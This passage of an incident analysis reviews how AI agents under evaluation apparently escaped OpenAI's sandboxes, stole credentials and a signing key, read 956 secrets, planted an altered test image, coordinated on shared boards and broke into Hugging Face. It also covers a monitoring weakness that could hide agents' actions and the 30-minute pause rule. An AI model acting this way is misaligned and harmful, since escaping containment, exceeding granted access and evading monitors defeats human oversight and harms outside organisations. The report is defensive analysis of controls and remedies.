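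Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the research model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An inventory of running models should prevent this kind of gap.

Agents had also tampered with a test image, a packaged copy of the software that a test machine runs. Starting on 9 July, they worked to make the package store supply an altered image under a trusted image's name, and they succeeded. Any workload that requested the trusted image could have received the altered one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run it, which is reassuring if the logs are complete. A system that checks an image's hash as well as its name, as Marlow's release gate does, would have rejected the altered image.

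### What better identity controls would have changed

Some of the damage depended on how OpenAI and others managed credentials and some on previously unknown software flaws, though most steps involved both.

| What went wrong | What better identity controls could have done | What they would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one credential | Given each run its own read-only credential, so that responders could identify it and cut it off | A flaw that could turn an ordinary credential into administrator access |
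| The second board needed no login | Required a login for every write | Agents that could still see one another's package requests |
| Agents read 956 secrets | Limited each service to the few secrets it needed | Full control of a machine, and so of any secrets that machine uses |
| Old Hugging Face credentials still worked | Made them expire soon after issue | Flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets |
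| Agents reused a stolen signing key | Replaced the key as soon as anyone knew of the theft | The flaw that let agents steal it |

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. No permission review would have found these, because the settings can be correct while the software that enforces them is faulty. Willison also relays OpenAI's account of a more ordinary mistake, in which service accounts had more permissions than they needed and agents exploited them to take control of the research cluster.

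SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the attackers could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials, and that the remedies are the familiar ones of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring. That seems right for the later stages at Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes, where unknown flaws mattered more.

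Better identities would probably have made the incident smaller and much easier to trace, but wouldn't have prevented it. The best chance to prevent it came on 27 June, when the responders knew which evaluation was responsible. Stopping that evaluation the same day would have needed no new technology, although a later run might have found the same flaws.

### The rule to pause within 30 minutes

When a most-severe alert is raised, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This rule is its main remedy for the decision of 27 June. The pages go out at any hour, and the people who receive them may end the experiment. The alerts come from automatic monitors that now read models' written reasoning and actions, and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

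As OpenAI describes it, people still have to order the pause, although CyberScoop calls it automatic. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert, and on tools that could halt every run of a given kind at once.

A pause at 12:33 on 19 July would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. This comparison slightly overstates the case for the rule, because that alert came from a different monitoring tool and might not have counted as severe. Half an hour can also be too long. On 11 July, agents posted live Hugging Face credentials on their board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its machines. A pause soon afterwards would still have prevented most of the break-in, but the agents would already have shared those credentials.

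The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June the activity was real, but responders may have considered it normal for a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It has promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but its August report doesn't name the roles.

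OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It has improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so the estimate tests them on a case they were partly designed to catch. They may do less well on an unfamiliar case.

Other changes reduce what agents can access. OpenAI removed the package store from the research environment involved, put high-risk code in more isolated sandboxes, and added two separate layers of network controls around them. It also requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

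### The September pause and the return to training

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to strengthen its research environments and test them with simulated attacks. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused again for its most capable models. The August changes had therefore left at least one gap, but if OpenAI's account is complete, it responded much faster than it had in June and July.

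Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI fixed the faults they had used and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents hadn't found a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out other routes.

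The scope also kept growing after OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face in July. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That total comes from a wider review of OpenAI's models' activity since July, so it isn't a count of organisations affected by the Hugging Face attack.

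On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. The 30-minute rule offers no protection against actions hidden this way, because the monitor wouldn't raise an alert.
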